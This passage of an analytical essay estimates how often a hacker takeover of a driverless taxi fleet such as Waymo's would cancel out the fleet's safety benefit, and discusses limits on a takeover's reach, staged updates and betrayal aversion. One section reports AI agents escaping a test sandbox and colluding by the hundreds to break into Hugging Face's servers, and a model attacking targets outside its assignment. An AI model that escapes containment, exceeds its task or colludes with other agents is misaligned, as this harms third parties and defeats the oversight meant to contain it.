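b = 55 × 208 ÷ 271.3 ≈ 42 serious crashes avoided a year.

The harm per takeover has to be a guess, because nobody is known to have taken over a driverless fleet. Suppose an intruder seizes 3,000 cars and a tenth of them crash seriously before anyone can stop them. Then h is 300, and the break-even frequency is

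42 ÷ 300 = 0.14 a year,

or one takeover every seven years. If takeovers came more often than that, they would cause more serious crashes than the software's careful driving prevents.

Some kinds of override do more harm than others, so f × h has to be worked out for each kind and then added up. If a fleet-wide stoppage caused one serious crash every year and a violent takeover caused 300 every 50 years, the total would be 1 + 300 ÷ 50 = 7 serious crashes a year, well below 42.

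The estimate of b does not depend much on the mileage figure. Waymo (2026) calculated in March that its cars were preventing a serious-injury crash about every eight days, or 46 a year. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, which gives 41 a year. All three figures rest on Waymo's own crash data, so their agreement is only a check on the arithmetic.

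The assumed fleet of 3,000 cars is out of date. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026. If a tenth of those crashed, h would be 449. A larger fleet should also drive more miles, and if each car drives as far as before, b rises from 42 to about 63 and the break-even stays at one takeover every seven years. If b stayed at 42, the break-even would be one every 11 years.

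Each car avoids about 0.014 serious crashes a year, or one every 71 years. Dividing 0.014 by the share of cars that crash seriously in a takeover gives the break-even frequency, which is the number of takeovers a year at which the harm equals the benefit. Fleet size doesn't affect this frequency because it multiplies both the harm and the benefit.

| Share of cars that crash seriously | Break-even frequency |
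|---|---|
| 1% | One takeover every nine months |
| 10% | One every 7 years |
| 50% | One every 36 years |
| 100% | One every 71 years |

So the guess about the share matters far more than the exact number of cars. An intruder who can only stop the cars might injure people in very few of them, but one who can accelerate them into junctions would do much more harm.

DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. On the same assumptions, the break-even would still be seven years, but one takeover would cause 2,000 serious crashes. A fleet of that size would also be a more tempting target, so f would probably rise while the break-even stayed the same.

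### Doubts about the benefit

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, found in its own study that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's own figure is 82 per cent. The reduction was 68 per cent for all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, too few to check the rate of serious crashes from which the 42 comes, but it makes it much harder to believe that the benefit comes from the way Waymo counts crashes.

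Empty miles are a bigger problem for this calculation. Nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). People who drive themselves don't add these empty miles. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty and its passengers would otherwise have driven, human drivers would have covered only half the distance and had about 29 serious crashes instead of 58. Waymo's cars had three, so they avoided 26, and b falls to about 20 a year. The break-even becomes one takeover every 15 years. The correction is smaller if the passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a human driver, since taxis also drive some miles empty.

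Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where its cars have recently had trouble. In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. An injury there would have counted against b, since no outsider interfered with the cars.

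### Limiting the reach of one takeover

The number of cars one intruder can command may be the easiest quantity to change. According to Bloomberg figures reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 200 in Atlanta in September 2026. The table uses the same value of b, 42, and the same assumption as before, that a tenth of the cars within reach crash seriously.

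| Cars within reach of one takeover | Serious crashes | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000, the whole assumed fleet | 300 | One every 7 years |
| 1,200, about the size of the San Francisco fleet | 120 | One every 3 years |
| 200, about the size of the Atlanta fleet | 20 | Two a year |
| 20 | 2 | 21 a year |

With only 20 cars within reach, takeovers could succeed every two or three weeks and the fleet would still prevent more serious crashes than it caused. (No company would survive that many takeovers, but the sum shows how much room there is for error about f.)

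These gains depend on the cities' systems being separate in practice. If each city has its own control server but all the servers share a flaw, an intruder who breaks into one can break into the others the same way. All 3,000 cars could still be taken over on the same night, in a dozen smaller attacks. The company needs separate keys and staff logins for each city, and a way to cut off the remaining cities once the first has been breached.

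Limiting how many cars a company can update at once also slows repairs. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road. All 3,791 affected cars had an interim update by the end of that day, because Waymo owns them and didn't have to notify anyone, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A rule that let Waymo update only a tenth of its cars each day would have left some of them without the update for more than a week.

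How much would such a delay cost? Take a fault that causes one serious crash a month across the fleet. If the company spreads the repair evenly over ten days, the average car waits five days, which costs about a sixth of a crash. Now suppose the update is corrupt and would crash a tenth of the cars that receive it. If the company notices after the first 300 cars, 30 crash instead of 300, so staging has prevented 270 crashes. Staging is worth the delay if more than about one update in 1,600 is corrupt in this way, since

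(1/6) ÷ 270 ≈ 1/1,600.

Updates are probably corrupt much less often than that. On these figures, Waymo would do better to send an urgent safety repair to every car at once and release routine updates in stages, since delaying them does almost no harm.

### What a clean record can show

A record without takeovers puts a limit on f, but a loose one. If takeovers happen independently at a steady rate f, the chance of seeing none in n years is e<sup>−fn</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

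e<sup>−fn</sup> = 0.05, so f = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Six years without a takeover give an upper bound on the takeover rate of one every two years, well above the break-even rate of one every seven. The company would need about 21 years without a takeover to rule out a rate above break-even.

Adding cars to a fleet doesn't shorten the wait, because an attack on their shared server would affect all of them or none. A fleet of 3,000 cars that runs for a year therefore provides one year of evidence about such attacks, although it provides 3,000 years of evidence about punctures, which happen to one car at a time. Pooling data from different companies helps a little. Five fleets with five clean years each would give 25 years and a bound of 0.12, just under the break-even, but only if the fleets were equally well defended and equally attractive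 to attackers.

Still, a clean record should change people's minds somewhat. On a standard Bayesian calculation, someone who initially expected one takeover every 10 years could lower that to one every 16 after six clean years. Someone who initially expected one every 100 years would move only to one every 106, so the estimate still depends mostly on the starting guess.

All of this assumes a steady rate. Suppose f starts at 0.02 a year and doubles annually. Over the first three years the expected number of takeovers is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.14, so the chance of having none is about 87 per cent. In the fourth year f reaches 0.16 and passes the break-even, so the company would probably still have a clean record when its fleet began to do more harm than good.

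An AI system can go years without being attacked because attackers have reasons to hold off. A criminal gang will ignore driverless taxis while there are few of them and hospitals pay ransoms more readily. A government that has found a way into a rival's fleet may save it for a war, since using it once would reveal the flaw. In both cases, what the attackers want can change within a week.

A company could learn more by paying skilled outsiders to attack its own system. If ten teams with a fixed budget tried to issue a driving command over the internet and three succeeded, the company would know roughly what a takeover costs. It could then ask who has that much money and a reason to spend it. This still wouldn't give a yearly rate of takeovers, but it would reflect present attackers and the present software.

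### AI and the cost of an attack

Few people have had both the skill to take over a car and a reason to hurt strangers in it. Good hacking software weakens this protection, because people who have the reason no longer need the skill.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of cyber task the best models can complete was doubling about every 4.7 months, or increasing roughly sixfold in a year. Break-ins may not increase as fast, because an attacker also needs a target, a motive and a way to avoid arrest.

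The institute later tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model, unprompted, attacked targets outside its assignment and completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A supply-chain attack corrupts software before the customer receives it, and somebody might use one to reach every car in a fleet. However, the testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking.

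Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. They got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

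Some security researchers blame carelessness for the incident. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told reporters that the agents had done what OpenAI trained them to do and that the sandbox's security was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne also blamed negligence. They may well be right, but their explanation is not very reassuring for the estimate of f. Hugging Face was attacked because another company had been careless, even though no person wanted to harm it. A taxi company could be attacked in the same way.

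The incident shows that hundreds of AI agents can work on one target at once, though not that they could steer a car. A human gang would struggle to find 700 competent hackers. If searching for a flaw takes an expert 1,000 hours, and software can do the work for a few thousand dollars, many more people can afford to try.

Defenders can use the same software to find the flaw first, and a car maker has an advantage over an attacker because it has the source code and can run the search before it ships the product. The benefit of finding a flaw depends on how quickly the maker can install a repair. Waymo could repair its whole fleet within a day, whereas FCA needed two years to reach nearly all of its Jeeps. If AI reduced the time from finding a flaw to exploiting it from a year to a week, Waymo would still be in time and FCA would be about two years late. Boston 25 News makes a similar comparison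 between Google, which could strengthen its defences, and hospitals or water plants, where patching software can take years. Finding the flaws in an old pacemaker does not make it safer if nobody can update it.

Defensive software can also cause failures. In 2024 a faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Its customers had installed the same product to protect themselves, so their systems all failed at the same time.

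John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that the most capable models need huge data centres, so they could not easily copy themselves onto other people's machines to keep running after a shutdown. Most attackers who use such a model therefore depend on a provider who can cut them off. This limit on attackers will weaken if smaller models catch up.

### Refusing anything an outsider can override

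Some people would avoid the whole calculation by refusing to give life-or-death decisions to any system that an outsider can override. Their argument has three steps:

1. An outsider can override any connected automated system.
2. Overriding a life-or-death decision can kill people.
3. Nobody should leave a life-or-death decision to something that an outsider can turn against the people who rely on it.

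Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, gives good reasons for the first two in *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018). He warns that once cars, medical devices and power stations are on the internet, hackers can threaten lives as well as data. He also describes the "class break", in which one flaw defeats every copy of a product at once. But he argues for regulation and for thinking harder about which machines to connect at all, rather than drawing the sweeping conclusion.

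The first premise is close enough to true, though an intruder could do much less through Waymo's remote advice than through Tesla's remote driving. The second premise is also true, but it applies to people as well, which weakens the argument. Doctors, pilots and judges make life-or-death decisions, and outsiders can deceive, bribe, threaten or command them.

A hospital experiment published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues shows how easily people can be deceived. A stranger phoned 22 nurses, said he was a doctor and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. Twenty-one of the nurses were going to give it when the researchers stopped them. The pills were harmless. The call was deceptive input, like a false instruction hidden in a chatbot's documents, and was about as effective.

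People can be harder to deceive under other conditions. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. A hospital can give its nurses both the knowledge and someone to ask.

Bribing a few people can also affect many decisions. In Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, two judges took about $2.8 million in connection with privately run detention centres for young people. One of them sent children there for trivial offences, and the state's supreme court later threw out thousands of juvenile cases. Two judges were enough because each child's case had to go through the same courtroom, which weakens the usual argument for human decisions, that outsiders have to corrupt people one at a time.

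The reply is still right about most human decisions. Suppose one taxi driver in 100 would crash on purpose for enough money. A gang that wanted 300 crashes would have to find 300 such drivers among 30,000, and any driver it approached could go to the police. With driverless cars, the gang needs only one attack that works on 3,000 of them, and it doesn't have to approach drivers who might report it. Human drivers can be corrupted more often, but fewer at a time. That is a reason to fear takeovers of machines more, but not to demand that machines be impossible to override, since nobody demands that of drivers.

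Some systems are also harder to corrupt than the person they replace. A hijacker can't threaten an automatic landing system, and a pump with a dose limit won't exceed it, however persuasive a caller is.

The third premise therefore fails as stated, but a weaker version survives, which is that nobody should build a system in which a single override can kill a great many people with nothing left to stop it. Aviation applies a similar rule to accidental faults, prohibiting designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic. The weaker version would exclude a fleet of 20,000 cars that obeys any signed command from one server, but would allow the same fleet if each car rejected any command to exceed the speed limit or drive into an obstacle, whoever sent it.

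Refusing to use these systems also harms people. A city that banned Waymo's cars because an outsider might take them over would again have its share of the 42 serious crashes every year.

### Letting whatever harms fewer people decide

The opposite argument starts from those victims and holds that a system should be given a task if it harms fewer people than humans do at the same task. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, is the best-known support for this view. It compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. The early start saved more lives in nearly all the futures modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, because people go on dying while a country waits and the cars improve as they gain experience.

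This is a convincing case against demanding near-perfection. To serve as a general rule about who should decide, the argument needs two premises: that the system harms fewer people even when overrides are included, and that the choice should depend only on the number of people harmed. The first premise depends on f, which nobody can measure. People object to the second on several grounds.

Three hundred crashes in one evening would do more harm than 300 spread over seven years, because hospitals have a limited number of surgeons and some people would die who would have survived on a normal day. The calculation can include this. If overcrowding doubled the harm from each crash, h would double, and the break-even would move from one takeover every seven years to one every 14. It is harder to say whether a disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over time. A town that loses 300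 people at once may never recover as a community, but if they had died one by one, their families would have grieved just as much.

Consent is another difficulty, because pedestrians do not choose to share the road with driverless cars. But they didn't choose to share it with drunk drivers either, and they have gained a good deal from the switch to driverless cars. Waymo reports 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 93 per cent, and 56 fewer that injured cyclists. The objection is much stronger where the people who gain and the people who lose are different. If a child-protection tool prevented ten injuries a year but wrongly separated five families, those families would get nothing in return, and the overall benefit would not answer their objection.

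The fewer-harms argument also leaves out who answers for the harm. A driver who kills someone through recklessness may go to prison. After a takeover, the intruder may be in another country, and the company can present itself as a victim. Who is held responsible affects the number of attacks as well as justice. Suppose a takeover causes 300 serious crashes, each costing $1 million. At one takeover every seven years, the expected loss is about $42 million a year, and halving the takeover rate f would be worth about $21 million a year. A company that had to pay the victims would have a reason to spend that much on security, while one that could blame the hackers would spend only enough to protect its reputation. A city may therefore lower f by making the company liable, which a comparison of harms misses if it treats f as fixed.

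Reasonable people could put f anywhere from one takeover in 100 years to one in two years, and the right decision flips between those values. Multiplying that guess by 300 doesn't make it more reliable. Kalra and Groves ran their model over many sets of assumptions and looked for the policy that did well in most of them. We can do the same here, using the number of serious crashes avoided each year minus those that takeovers cause. The right-hand column assumes that limits on reach slow the company down enough to reduce the 42 by four.

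| Takeovers | Whole fleet of 3,000 within reach | Only 20 cars within reach |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 years | 39 | 38 |
| One in 7 years | −1 | 38 |
| One in 2 years | −108 | 37 |

A ban would score zero in every row. The fleet without limits is best only if takeovers are very rare, and then by a single crash. The fleet with limits scores almost the same whatever f is, so a city could permit it without first agreeing on how common takeovers will be, which nobody can determine. These results assume that the limits work. They also depend on b, so a system whose ordinary benefit is small or unproven would not justify the same permission.

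### Betrayal aversion

Many people would still feel that a death caused by the safer machine is worse than a death in an ordinary crash. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff tested a similar feeling in *Betrayal Aversion* (2003). In one experiment, people chose between two airbags. With the first, a driver in a serious accident had a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the force of the airbag would kill her.

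Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two airbags. In 10,000 serious accidents, the first would leave 200 drivers dead and the second 101, but most people chose the first. They did the same with smoke alarms and vaccines, preferring the worse product if the better one had a tiny chance of causing the harm it was supposed to prevent. When the researchers replaced that chance with an equally small risk that didn't involve the product causing that harm, most people chose the safer option. So the participants could evidently compare the numbers, but they disliked the source of the extra 0.01 per cent risk.

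How much would someone have to dislike it for the choice to make sense? If a death caused by the airbag counts as w ordinary deaths, the first airbag is better only when

2 > 1 + 0.01 × w,

which means that w is more than 100. Hardly anyone would accept this on reflection. A parent fitting an airbag for her daughter would not let 99 extra drivers in 10,000 die so that one of them could avoid being killed by the airbag. As a choice between those two products, on those numbers, the preference is a mistake. Gershoff and Koehler traced it partly to emotion in a later paper, *Safety First?* (2011), and that fits.

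There are better reasons to be wary of override. The people in the experiment knew the exact risk of betrayal, and an airbag's risk stays the same each year because no one is trying to increase it. The passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't know the risk, and somebody may be working to increase it. A taxi company, unlike an airbag, can also betray people in Baier's sense. Someone who avoids the company after one proven betrayal has learned something about how it will behave next time, and she gives its competitors a reason to behave better.

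A person who thinks betrayal is worse in itself can add a weight, w, to the formula, which makes the break-even frequency b ÷ (w × h). If she counts a crash caused by a takeover as twice as bad as any other, she should accept Waymo's fleet as long as takeovers happen less than once every 14 years. At the weight of 100 implied by the airbag choices, she would have to be confident that they happen less than once in about 700 years.
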